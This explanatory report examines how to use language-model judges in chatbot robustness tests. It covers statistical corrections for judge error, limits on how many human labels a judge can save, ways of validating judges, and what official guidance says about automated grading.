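Suppose a judge marks 67 of 1,000 replies as failures. On labelled replies, it passes 475 of 500 acceptable ones and catches 90 of 100 failures. The failure rate corrected for the judge's errors is 2.0%, with an interval from 0% to 4.9%. Grading 10,000 replies instead of 1,000 reduces the standard error only from about 1.5 to 1.2 points, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, the share of acceptable replies that the judge passes.

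The term q(1 − q)/n treats the questions as a sample of all those customers might ask. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguish performance on all such items from performance on a fixed benchmark. A tester should say which one the interval describes.

Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time in simulations, whereas intervals based on raw verdicts almost never did. They also estimated how often people preferred each of six chatbots, using GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the human votes for calibration. Between 95% and 99% of these intervals contained the true win rate, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide can separate a strong chatbot from a weak one but are far too wide to test a failure rate against a 5% threshold.

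### How many labels a strict threshold needs

At low failure rates, estimating specificity takes far more labels than estimating sensitivity. The formula multiplies the error in sensitivity by the failure rate, p, so an estimate of sensitivity based on 100 failures adds less than 0.1 points to the standard error in the refund example. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling small pilot samples of acceptable and unacceptable outputs, then dividing the remaining labels between the two groups according to the judge's apparent errors. In this example, their rule means labelling about ten acceptable outputs for every unacceptable one.

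The table shows how many acceptable outputs people would have to label if the true failure rate were 2%, the judge's sensitivity were known to be 0.90, and the number of judge verdicts were unlimited. The last row shows how many randomly chosen outputs people would have to label without a judge.

| Specificity | Labels for a standard error of 0.5 points | Labels for a standard error of 0.25 points |
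|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 2,530 | 10,100 |
| 0.98 | 970 | 3,890 |
| 0.99 | 480 | 1,920 |
| No judge | 780 | 3,140 |

With a specificity of 0.95, the tester would need about three times as many labels with the judge as without it. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels alone. To meet this condition, a judge that is equally accurate on acceptable and unacceptable outputs must classify 98.1% of each correctly at a failure rate of 2%, and 85.4% at a failure rate of 50%.

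A tester who only needs to know whether the failure rate is below a threshold can adjust the threshold instead of the reported rate. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach. If the threshold is 5%, a chatbot with that true failure rate would have a reported rate of 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.25% with the refund judge. The tester then subtracts a safety margin of 1.645 standard errors from 9.25%, which limits the chance of passing a chatbot whose true failure rate is 5% or more to about 5%. With 1,000 judged replies and the same 600 labels as before, the margin is 2.2 points, so the chatbot passes if the judge fails less than 7.1% of its replies.

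A chatbot with a true failure rate of 2% would pass this test only about 63% of the time. If the tester ignored the judge and had people label 600 randomly chosen replies, the same chatbot would pass more than 99% of the time. This comparison understates the judge's disadvantage, because finding 100 real failures for calibration would take about 5,000 random labels.

In experiments on toxic comments and unsafe replies, Feng and colleagues found that their test could clearly outperform human labels alone when the judge was accurate, but not when it was poor. They also warn against using the same labels to choose a judge and estimate its error rates, since the judge that looks best in a sample may do so partly by chance.

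### Prediction-powered inference

The corrections so far start from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of the same name, measures the judge's average error directly and subtracts it. It makes no assumptions about how the judge works. In the refund test, the steps could be:

1. The judge grades 10,000 replies and fails 6.7% of them.
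2. People label 500 other replies, chosen at random from the same test, and the judge grades these too. People fail ten (2.0%) and the judge fails 34 (6.8%).
3. The judge has overstated the failure rate in this sample by 4.8 points.
4. The tester subtracts 4.8 points from 6.7% and reports 1.9%.

As a formula, with h for the human failure rate in the labelled sample,

p = q_all − (q_sample − h)

The estimate is correct on average even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge makes it imprecise. A later version, PPI++, therefore adds a weight λ:

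p = h + λ(q_all − q_sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original method, and with λ = 0 it ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human labels. For n labelled and N unlabelled outputs, it is

λ = p(Se − q) / [(1 + n/N)·q(1 − q)]

In the example, λ is about 0.25, and the estimate is 2.0% + 0.25 × (6.7% − 6.8%), or just under 2.0%. The table compares the methods for this judge, with 10,000 judged and 500 labelled replies.

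| Method | Average error | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | 4.7 points too high | 0.25 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | About zero | 1.19 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | Zero | 1.02 points |
| Human labels alone | Zero | 0.63 points |
| PPI++ | About zero | 0.55 points |

The raw verdicts give a precise but wrong estimate of the failure rate. The original form of prediction-powered inference is less precise than human labels alone because the judge misjudges 5.1% of replies, while only 2% are unacceptable. PPI++ gives the judge's verdicts little weight and gains a little precision from them.

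The ranking of these methods holds beyond this example. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. They also prove that for pass-or-fail verdicts, no standard method can improve on PPI++ with the best weight.

Lee and colleagues nevertheless prefer Rogan–Gladen because it works even when the labelled sample and the test have different failure rates. Suppose the tester adds edited replies until half of the labelled sample is unacceptable. The refund judge would fail 47.5% of that sample, so it would appear to understate failures by 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference would then adjust the test's measured rate from 6.7% to 9.2%, while Rogan–Gladen would still give 2%.

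The Rogan–Gladen correction works here only if the edited replies are as easy to judge as the chatbot's own failures. If the judge's accuracy varies between kinds of reply, such as short and long ones, Lee and colleagues suggest correcting each group separately before combining the results. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a related method that builds the judge's error rates into the estimate and can let them differ between groups.

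### How many human labels a judge can save

Even the best correction saves only a limited number of labels. Dorner and colleagues measure the saving by how many human labels would give the same precision without a judge. With unlimited judge verdicts, the largest possible gain is

factor = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the refund example ρ² is 0.23 and the factor is 1.29, so 500 labels plus any number of judge verdicts are worth at most about 650 labels.

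Their main theorem concerns a judge that agrees with people on at least half of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the tested model gets right. In other words, the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model. In that case ρ² is at most ½ and the factor is at most 2, so the judge can save at most half of the human labels. The theorem assumes that

- both the judge and the people give pass-or-fail verdicts,
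- people label a random sample of the outputs under test,
- the estimate is correct on average, and
- the method uses only the verdicts, not the content of the prompts.

For example, suppose 2% of outputs are failures, and a judge flags all of them along with an equal number of acceptable outputs. Each flagged output is then equally likely to be a failure or not. None of the outputs that the judge passed are failures, but about half of the original variance in whether an output fails remains among the flagged ones.

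Dorner and colleagues focused mainly on new models that are more capable than their judges. But the condition also holds in many robustness tests of ordinary chatbots, because failure rates in those tests are low. At a failure rate of 2%, any judge that agrees with people on 98% of replies or fewer is subject to the limit. At a failure rate of 50%, the refund judge makes far fewer mistakes than the chatbot, and the factor rises to 3.6. A judge can therefore save more labels in a test of a successful attack than in a test of typos.

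A more accurate judge raises the limit gradually. The factor for prediction-powered inference is at most 4 if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, and at most 8 if it makes a quarter as many. In experiments on exam questions and MT-Bench, the factor stayed below 2 except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of pass-or-fail verdicts raised the factor somewhat, and it then slightly exceeded 2 for Llama 3 70B as well.

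Dorner and colleagues see two main ways around the limit. A judge can save more labels when checking an answer is much easier than producing it, which may be true of the refund test if the judge has the shop's policy. Dividing the outputs into groups before sampling may also help, although in their tests it rarely raised the gain above a factor of two for the strongest models.

Later work has mostly supported the limit. Chen and colleagues' proof implies that, in large samples, methods with a small bias cannot beat it either. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena and found none accurate enough for their correction to beat human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for this.

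Reusing error rates from an earlier test avoids the limit, because the tester needs no new labels. Lee and colleagues' method allows this as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. But if specificity has fallen from 0.95 to 0.93 since then, the corrected failure rate is 4.3% when the true rate is 2%, and the tester would need new human labels to discover the mistake.

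## Whether an unverified judge can verify another model

A tester who corrects a judge's error rates with human labels no longer has to take the judge's word. But a sceptic can still object that using one language model to test another only moves the question of reliability from the tested model to the judge. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *Who Validates the Validators?*, where they write that automated evaluators "simply inherit all the problems of the LLMs they evaluate". The argument has four premises:

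1. A robustness verdict is only as good as the judge that gives it.
2. The judge is a neural network, and its own robustness is in question.
3. Checking the judge takes another oracle, which decides whether the judge's verdicts are right.
4. That oracle needs checking too.

If all four premises are true, every check needs another check, and no robustness verdict is based on anything verified. Each proposed way to stop this regress denies a different premise.

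| Stopping point | What its supporters deny |
|---|---|
| People label a sample of outputs | That the last oracle needs checking too (4) |
| A program runs code or checks a proof | That the judge has to be a neural network (2) |
| The tester perturbs what the judge reads | That checking a judge takes another oracle (3) |
| The judge passes on uncertain cases, or the tester corrects its average error | That a verdict is only as good as the judge (1) |

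### What gives a verdict its authority

If a developer disputes a verdict, the tester needs a basis for defending it. *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, Mughal and Bilal's review of 83 studies, calls this basis the source of authority and separates it from the mechanism, which is how a test arrives at pass or fail. Their example is a function that decides whether a year is a leap year and returns "false" for 1900. A tester could defend this answer with the rule that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400, with a second program that gives the same answer, or with only a language model's recall. The verdict is the same in each case, but it is much easier to defend with the rule than with the model's recall.

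"LLM-as-a-judge" is the name of a mechanism, so it doesn't tell anyone what the verdict rests on. In the refund test, the judge could have any of three sources of authority:

- A specification. The prompt contains the shop's 30-day policy, and the tester can show the policy to anyone who disputes the verdict.
- A person's criteria. The tester decides for this test that a reply must also sound friendly, and can defend the verdict only by defending that decision.
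- Trained knowledge. The prompt just asks whether the reply is correct. The judge then relies on whatever it learned about refunds in training, and the tester has nothing to point to except the judge.

Mughal and Bilal write that an oracle of the last kind "can be wrong with no signal that it is". Of the 83 studies, 35 relied mainly on a specification, 17 on the model's own knowledge and seven on a person's criteria. The other 24 used existing code, another implementation or an earlier version of the program. The oracle needed no specification in 42 of the studies.

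These counts cover only ordinary software, because the review excludes tests of language models. The distinction also applies to chatbots, but it is conceptual, since Mughal and Bilal rank sources by how well a tester can defend a verdict, not by measured error rates. The policy determines the right answer, but a judge that has the policy in its prompt can still misread it, so the tester has to find out how often the judge applies it correctly. Few of the reviewed studies did equivalent checks on their own oracles. Only 13 planted faults in a program to see whether the oracle caught them, while 52 compared the oracle with one already known to be correct.

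### Human labels and shifting criteria

The chain of judges checking other judges seems to end naturally with people, although their standard can change while they are applying it. Whether a reply is acceptable depends on what the shop and its customers would accept, so there may be no further fact for people to be wrong about. On this view, human labels set the standard and don't need another oracle to check them.

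Shankar and colleagues studied EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for a model's outputs, generates checks for them and compares the checks with the user's own grades. Nine practitioners who had built products with language models used it for up to 40 minutes each. In the standard task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out their criteria by grading, which the researchers call criteria drift.

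Two participants at first failed every output that contained an entity that wasn't a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to pass those in which most entities were proper nouns. Others added criteria when they came across a new kind of bad output. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which makes the labels look more reliable than they are.

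More time might not have settled the criteria. Shankar and colleagues argue that participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, so new outputs could always prompt new changes. They compare this to courts, whose standards develop as new cases arrive. The study had only nine participants and one main task, which is weak evidence for such a general claim, and a written policy leaves less room for drift than the phrase "well-known entity". A reply that promises 90 days breaks the shop's policy no matter how many replies the labeller has already read. Drift is more likely with a reply such as "You have 17 days left to return the jacket." A labeller might fail it at first for leaving out the 30-day rule, then accept it after reading twenty others like it.

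In a robustness test, drift in a labeler's standards can look like an effect of the perturbation. Suppose 8% of the replies to clean questions and 8% of the replies to misspelled questions are of the "17 days left" kind. If a person labels the clean set first and fails such replies, but has come to accept them by the time they label the misspelled set, the typos will appear to have lowered the failure rate by 8 percentage points. The tester can prevent this by shuffling the two sets together and hiding which is which.

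Shankar and colleagues suggest having people reassess earlier outputs whenever they change their criteria. A tester could go further by using a first round of labelling only to write the rubric, then keeping the rubric unchanged while labelling a fresh sample. Those labels can then end the regress of judges checking judges, but only for that rubric. They also cover only a sample, because labelling every output by hand would make the judge unnecessary.

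### Checks by code

Sometimes a program can replace the judge. If the shop's chatbot can issue refunds itself, a few lines of code can check whether the right amount reached the right customer. A person can verify that code by reading it, which ends the regress. Participants in the EvalGen study found code easier to trust than a model's verdicts for this reason, although one would read only functions of about ten lines or less.

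Readable code can still check the wrong thing. All the participants wanted outputs without hashtags, but they meant different things by it. Given a tweet containing "#Nike", one wanted the model to leave Nike out, and another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same code, which only checked for the character "#" and so matched only what the second participant wanted.

A language model can write such checks, and may be better at this than at judging. *Test Oracle Automation in the Era of LLMs* (Molina, Gorla and d'Amorim, 2025) cites a study in which models were better at writing checks for software than at classifying existing checks as correct or incorrect. But among the studies it reviews, the best approach detected only 64 of the more than 800 real bugs in a standard collection. Molina and colleagues also point out that a check can pass every test in a set and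 still be wrong for other inputs.

### Why a proof about a score is not a proof of acceptability

A formal proof can cover every input in a defined set, including inputs that nobody has tried. It requires a property in mathematical form, however, and "acceptable reply" has none. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) propose a way around this in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They let a second neural network, the specification network, stand in for a property that nobody can write down. In their example, f is a network that drives a car, g is a network that detects stop signs, and the property is

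if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate, for every camera image x

They built a verifier for such properties and tested it on small image classifiers, with a separate specification network for each class of image. For traffic signs, shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels, it proved that every classifier output the right sign whenever the specification network detected it. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every case but one, where it ran out of time.

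These proofs are about what g detects, not the signs actually on the road. If g misses a stop sign behind a branch, the property requires nothing of the car for that image, so the proof holds even if the car drives on. If g never detected a sign, every car would satisfy the property.

The same gap appears when a judge supplies the property. Let D be the judge's verdict and G the ideal oracle, which is always right. At best, a proof could establish that D(f(x)) is true for every perturbed question x in some set, meaning that the judge would pass every reply. The tester wants to know that G(f(x)) is true, meaning that every reply is acceptable. Getting from one to the other takes a further step:

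D(f(x)) ⇒ G(f(x)) for every x in the set

A proof that a judge accepts all of a model's replies shows that they have the intended property only if the judge is sound on those replies, meaning that it accepts only those with the property. Nobody can prove this soundness without a formal definition of the property, and a tester who had one could use it directly instead of the judge. High accuracy on a labelled sample isn't enough, because the proof must cover every question in the set, including those whose replies the judge gets wrong. Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network, which acts as the judge, on different data from the tested network, and preferably with a different architecture. This makes shared errors less likely but doesn't prove that the judge is sound.

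Another option is to verify the judge itself. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) attempts this for guardrail classifiers, which are networks that screen text for harmful content. The researchers marked out regions of a classifier's internal representation space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. The classifier's last step is a sigmoid function, which always rises as its input rises, so they could work out exactly whether a whole region lies above the threshold for harmful text. If any part of the region doesn't, the classifier has a hole there. They trained three toxic-text classifiers, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and found holes in all three with every configuration of box-shaped regions they tried.

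A hole may not match any text a person could write, because the regions are continuous and texts are discrete. Even a classifier without holes would be verified only for the chosen regions. Someone still has to decide which texts are harmful and how far a region should extend around them.

### Stress tests of the judge

A tester can also test the judge itself by perturbing what it reads. If the judge passes a reply but fails a paraphrase with the same meaning, the tester can tell that one verdict is wrong without knowing which. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND built a tool for such tests, which they describe in *Judge Reliability Harness*. The tool changes an output's layout, wording or length, or resubmits it unchanged, and checks whether the judge still gives the expected verdict. It can also reverse an output's meaning, which should change the verdict.

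The four judges tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often they gave the expected verdict, averaged across the four. On FORTRESS and HarmBench, the judges mostly answer yes or no to a question about harmful content, while on PERSUADE they score a school essay from 1 to 6.

| Change to the output | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
|---|---|---|---|
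| None (repeated unchanged) | 83% | 68% | 38% |
| Blank lines, extra spaces or indentation | 73–83% | 50–62% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 58% | 72% | 60% |
| Longer version | 65% | 77% | 43% |
| Meaning reversed | 50% | 63% | – |

Dev and colleagues conclude that no judge was reliable on every benchmark and that layout changes hurt reliability more than wording changes. Their table supports the first conclusion better than the second. On PERSUADE, the judges did just as badly on unchanged essays as on reformatted ones, so layout can't explain most of the low scores. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing hurt reliability more than layout changes did. The samples are also small, with about ten original outputs per benchmark. A judge that gets five of ten right has a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81%.

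A fourth benchmark, AgentHarm, contains records of AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks. The researchers edited 16 records to include a violation and 16 to satisfy the rubric. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet here, missed five of the 16 violations, and the other three judges missed two each. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly failed four of the 16 acceptable records, and the others failed one each. The best panel of three judges was no more accurate than its best members.

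Stress tests can expose an unreliable judge but can't show that a judge is reliable, because a judge that approves every answer would be perfectly stable. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Its study of 102 cases met every requirement for cloned answers but missed both strict requirements for usefulness on the target task. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures accuracy separately from resistance to bias, and reports how far judges' errors overlap and whether their verdicts can be traced.

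Reversing an output's meaning catches a judge that passes everything, but only if the tester knows what the new verdict should be. Someone also has to confirm that each paraphrase kept the original meaning. In the RAND study, GPT-4o mini wrote most of the changes, Gemini 3 Pro checked them and people reviewed the results. The reviewers changed nothing on the three benchmarks in the table, but they had to edit 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records with violations. The tests therefore relied on outside checks, some of them by another language model.

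### Passing uncertain cases upward

A judge that is often wrong may still be right when it is confident. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) build on this in *Trust or Escalate*, which describes a method for pairwise comparisons. A cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger judge. If the strongest judge isn't confident either, the method gives no verdict. The tester chooses a target, such as 85% agreement with people, and the method guarantees

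P(judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the confidence a judge needs and α is the tolerated share of disagreements, here 0.15. For a single judge, the procedure is as follows:

1. People label a calibration sample, usually of 500 pairs.
2. The judge predicts the verdicts of several simulated annotators. For each of them, it sees a few labelled examples, such as five verdicts by one real person. The average probability of the most likely verdict is the judge's confidence.
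3. The tester starts with a very high λ, such as 0.999, and counts how often the judge disagrees with people on the calibration pairs that reach it.
4. From this count, the tester calculates an upper limit for the true disagreement rate, which holds with 90% confidence.
5. The tester lowers λ step by step and keeps the last value before the upper limit exceeds α.

Suppose 200 pairs reach a confidence of 0.9, and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 10% and its upper limit is about 13%, which is below the 15% maximum, so the tester can try a lower confidence threshold. At 0.8, there are 300 pairs and 39 disagreements. The observed rate is 13%, but the upper limit is about 16%, so the tester keeps the threshold at 0.9. With several judges, the tester repeats the procedure for each judge on the pairs that the previous judges left undecided, and splits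 the 10% risk of error among the judges.

Judges are overconfident, and simulated annotators reduce this problem. On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo's confidence differed from its actual rate of agreement with people by an average of about 0.22 when it stated its confidence directly, and 0.10 with simulated annotators. Jung and colleagues then tested a chain of Mistral 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on three datasets, randomly splitting each into calibration and test data 1,000 times.

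| Dataset | Target agreement | Pairs that received a verdict | Splits that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts | 90% | 55.7% | 90.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 85% | 63.2% | 91.0% |
| Auto-J, which allows ties | 80% | 42.6% | 90.2% |

The guarantee held about 90% of the time, in line with its confidence level. GPT-4 Turbo alone agreed with people on about 78% of the Chatbot Arena pairs and 63% of the Auto-J pairs, so the chain agreed with people more often than its strongest member did by leaving out difficult cases. People also disagreed more about those cases. On Chatbot Arena, an average of 82% of annotators sided with the majority on the pairs the chain left undecided, compared with 90% on the others.

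The undecided cases made up more than a third of the total on Chatbot Arena, and a tester who drops them from a robustness test will underestimate the failure rate if failures are more common among them. People would have to label these cases, or at least a random sample of them. The guarantee covers only agreement, which can be high even if a judge misses every failure. A tester who adapts the method to pass-or-fail grading would therefore need a separate guarantee for real failures.

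### Does calibration end the regress?

Feng and colleagues call the usual practice of treating a judge's verdicts as the truth "blind trust". They argue that a tester can use an imperfect judge safely after estimating its error rates from human labels. If they are right, the tester doesn't have to verify the judge. A failure rate can be correct even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are wrong, because the tester can adjust it for the judge's estimated error rates.

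Their guarantee assumes that each reply has a fixed true verdict and that the labelled and judged replies are independent samples from the same source. Criteria drift casts doubt on the first assumption, though a fixed rubric largely restores it. Sceptics object to the second because a perturbation may produce replies unlike any in the labelled sample, and judges have been less accurate on unfamiliar outputs.

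Some shifts do little harm. Jung and colleagues calibrated their judges on answers from one group of chatbots and tested them on answers from another. With a target of 85%, the share of pairs that received a verdict fell from 63.2% to 55.4%, but 91.0% of the splits still met the target. Defenders of calibration can add that no instrument or human labeller has been checked on everything they will ever judge. If the regress argument rules out every oracle checked only on a sample, it also rules out people. That is a good reply to someone who wants certainty, and it leaves calibration as a sound basis for verdicts on outputs from the same source as the labelled ones.

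Correcting for a judge's measured error rate is less reliable when someone has changed the outputs in response to the judge. An attacker may do this on purpose, but a developer can do it unintentionally. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 unacceptable replies in a test of 1,000, and the judge catches 45 of them with no false alarms, which is a sensitivity of 90%. The developer fixes exactly those 45 and repeats the test. The judge now flags no failures, and correcting for a sensitivity of 90% still gives a failure rate of zero. But five replies are still unacceptable, and the judge misses all of them, so its sensitivity has dropped to zero even though nobody has changed it. The tester can discover this only by having people label replies from the repaired chatbot.

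## What standards and official guidance say about automated judges

Official guidance now calls for checking a language model judge against human judgments, but doesn't specify how accurate the judge must be. The most detailed text is *Best Practice*, on automated evaluation of language models, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network is a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced *Best Practice* on 23 July as the Network's first best-practice guidance.

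### Which texts exist and whom they bind

The Network wrote its guidance for third-party evaluators, such as a company that a shop hires to test its chatbot. The guidance builds on AI 800-2, a draft by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented the draft in January 2026, described its adoption as voluntary and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the Network still cited it as an initial public draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) has since invited comments on a draft about another kind of evaluation.

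NIST (2026) reported in February that the Network's preliminary consensus on automated evaluation reflected many of NIST's own efforts, including the draft. The Network's advice is therefore not independent of NIST's, and if both recommend the same practice, that support is weaker than if two groups had reached the same conclusion separately.

ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, TS 42119-8, on the quality of systems that answer text prompts with text. It will build on ISO/IEC 23282, the unfinished standard on scoring language tasks. In Singapore, the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation have published a *Starter Kit* for testing applications built on language models. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), an article in the trade publication IT Brief, reports Google's advice on auditing judges.

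| Text | Status | Relevance to robustness tests |
|---|---|---|
| The Network's guidance | Published July 2026 | Mostly about capabilities; excludes attack tests |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Initial public draft; comments closed 31 March 2026 | Mostly about capabilities; many practices also apply to robustness |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Working-group draft in mid-2026 | Covers quality and safety, including attack tests |
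| ISO/IEC 23282 | Draft; comments closed 4 November 2026 | Covers metrics for language tasks |
| Singapore's *Starter Kit* | Version 1.0, 2026 | Covers the safety and reliability of applications |
| Google's advice | Reported October 2026 | Covers judges in general |

None of these texts is legally binding on its own. A shop could bind a testing company to one by writing it into their contract, and a regulator could refer to a finished standard in its rules. Google's method is one company's advice, and Google also develops models that testers use as judges.

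### Checking the judge against people

The Network wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate grading, because automation favours qualities that a machine can score easily. In the refund test, a machine can score whether the deadline is right more easily than whether an anxious customer would understand the reply. A tester who automates the grading may therefore end up testing only the deadline.

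The Network suggests using judges with detailed rubrics to grade answers that a program cannot verify. It advises evaluators to validate the judge's outputs against human judgements on a representative sample, but doesn't specify how large the sample should be, who should label it, which statistic to calculate or how much agreement is enough. Its bibliography lists the paper by Guerdan and colleagues on cases where more than one verdict is reasonable, but the Network doesn't say what to do when the human labels conflict.

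The word "representative" also lets a tester choose what the sample should represent. A random sample of replies to correctly spelled questions represents the chatbot's ordinary use, but it can't show how well the judge handles replies to misspelled ones. The Network doesn't ask for a separate sample for each condition. It does ask evaluators to use the same rubric and judge for all the outputs they compare. This prevents false differences caused by changing the rubric or judge, but the judge can still be less accurate on one set of replies than on the other.

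Lagonsin reports Google's warning that a lenient judge can appear accurate if most outputs in the sample are acceptable. Google therefore recommends measuring agreement with human experts in a way that corrects for chance, as Cohen's kappa does. A tester still needs the judge's sensitivity and specificity to correct a failure rate for the judge's errors.

The Network says only that evaluators should check the grader's "bias and calibration", and doesn't name any particular bias or describe a test for one. Google lists several biases, including preferences for longer answers, for certain positions in the prompt and for outputs from related models. But the method Lagonsin describes doesn't include the simplest test for position bias, which is to swap the order of two answers.

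### Changing the rubric

The Network allows evaluators to refine a rubric after seeing early outputs, as long as they document what they changed, why, and how it affected the results. They should make such changes on different data from the data behind the final result. As a starting point, the Network suggests dividing the test items into three separate sets:

- two to five items for first experiments,
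- 70–80% of the items for tuning the prompts and settings, and
- 20–30% for the final evaluation, which evaluators should not look at until tuning is complete.

Keeping the sets separate prevents a tester from adjusting the rubric until the judge happens to agree with one set of labels. The percentages suit a small benchmark better than they suit validating a judge. If a tester has 1,000 labelled replies and 5% of them are failures, the final set would contain only 10 to 15 failures, too few for a useful estimate of the judge's sensitivity. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set usually matters more. The tester could instead tune the rubric on 200 replies and keep 800 for the final check, which would then include about 40 failures.

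### Recording the judge and its prompt

The Network asks evaluators to keep task logs, which record what the tested model did, and judge logs, which record how the judge assessed its outputs. It also asks them to record the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates and scoring configuration. These records would normally include the judge's name, prompt and rubric, although the Network doesn't list these individually.

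The provider matters because two companies can offer the same model with different capabilities, for example if one has compressed it to save memory. The Network raises this problem for tested models, but it applies equally to judges. A tester who records only the judge model's name may be unable to reproduce its verdicts with another provider.

The Network says that evaluators should keep logs and that documentation helps others assess a test, but it doesn't require evaluators to publish the judge's prompt or its verdicts. The NIST draft appears to go further. According to Princeton University researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators consider releasing results for individual test items as well as averages, and it describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

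Publishing transcripts of both passed and failed replies would let an outsider label the replies again and calculate the judge's error rates.

The Princeton researchers give another reason to release transcripts. They used a language model to check the full records of AI agents on τ-bench, a customer service benchmark, against rules such as charging the correct amount. Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models they tested, which the final scores would not have shown. But the language model that checked the records is itself a judge, and the researchers don't report in their comment how often people agreed with it.

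### Repeated runs

The Network recommends several trials per test item to reduce uncertainty and measure how much results vary. It defines a trial as one attempt at solving an item, so the repetition applies to the tested model. It doesn't ask evaluators to run the judge more than once on the same output, although it urges particular care with graders whose verdicts can vary. It also warns that outputs can vary even at temperature 0.

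Repeating only the chatbot's part can lead a tester to blame the chatbot for the judge's inconsistency. Suppose the chatbot answers every question acceptably in three trials, and the judge passes each acceptable reply with a probability of 0.9, independently each time. The three verdicts will be mixed on

1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³ = 27%

of the questions. The chatbot will seem to give good and bad replies to the same question, even though all its replies were good. To separate the two sources of variation, the tester has to grade some of the replies several times.

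Lagonsin reports that Google's method calls for teams to show the judge the same output repeatedly and calculate the variance of its scores. Google interprets high variance as a sign that the rubric is too ambiguous. That is one possible cause, but a borderline reply will also produce mixed verdicts under a clear rubric.

The Princeton researchers say the NIST draft also covers the number of trials, but mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They want repeated trials to be a basic requirement. Their own study covered 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, and they ran each task five times. They also want NIST to recommend tests with reworded prompts, because they found that agents often failed when a request was rephrased with the same meaning.

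Their study also concludes that grading errors distort measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. Some tasks in τ-bench had wrong answer keys, so an agent that was rightly confident it had solved a task could look overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, nearly all the agents predicted their own success more accurately. These errors came from the benchmark's answer keys, but a language model judge that wrongly fails a correct answer would have the same effect.

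### Uncertainty and the use of several judges

The Network wants results reported with standard errors or intervals, but doesn't say whether these should include the judge's errors. The Princeton researchers report that the NIST draft distinguishes two sources of variation, the randomness of the tested model's outputs and the choice of test items. A judge's consistent errors come from neither source, so an interval based only on these two leaves them out.

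The Network says evaluators "may also consider" prediction-powered inference, which uses a labelled sample to correct the average error. They may also use several judges or rubrics and calculate how well these agree.

Google recommends using at least two different models as judges and comparing their assessments. Lagonsin reports that their consensus is meant to help teams notice, without immediate human review, when evaluation quality is declining. This works if only one judge gets worse. But if the chatbot being tested starts giving a new kind of wrong answer that neither judge detects, both will pass it and their agreement may rise.

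Google also suggests giving each judge a single criterion, so that good writing doesn't raise the score for accuracy. In the refund test, one judge could check the deadline and another the tone. A friendly reply that promises 90 days would then pass on tone and fail on the deadline. The tester would still need a rule for combining the two verdicts, because averaging them would let a friendly tone make up for the wrong deadline.

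### What an assessor could demand

An assessor who reviews the refund test under the Network's guidance could ask the tester for:

- the reason for using a judge instead of a program,
- the human labels for a representative sample, with the judge's verdicts on the same replies,
- the judge's logs, its rubric and settings, and a record of every change to them, and
- a standard error or interval for the reported failure rate.

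If the tester refused, the assessor could report that the test didn't follow the guidance, but could compel compliance only if a contract or another rule required it. The guidance is a weaker basis for such a report or demand when the test is an attack test, because the Network leaves those out of its scope. TS 42119-8 may eventually fill this gap, though ISO's summary mentions attack tests, the interpretation of results and documentation, but not judges.

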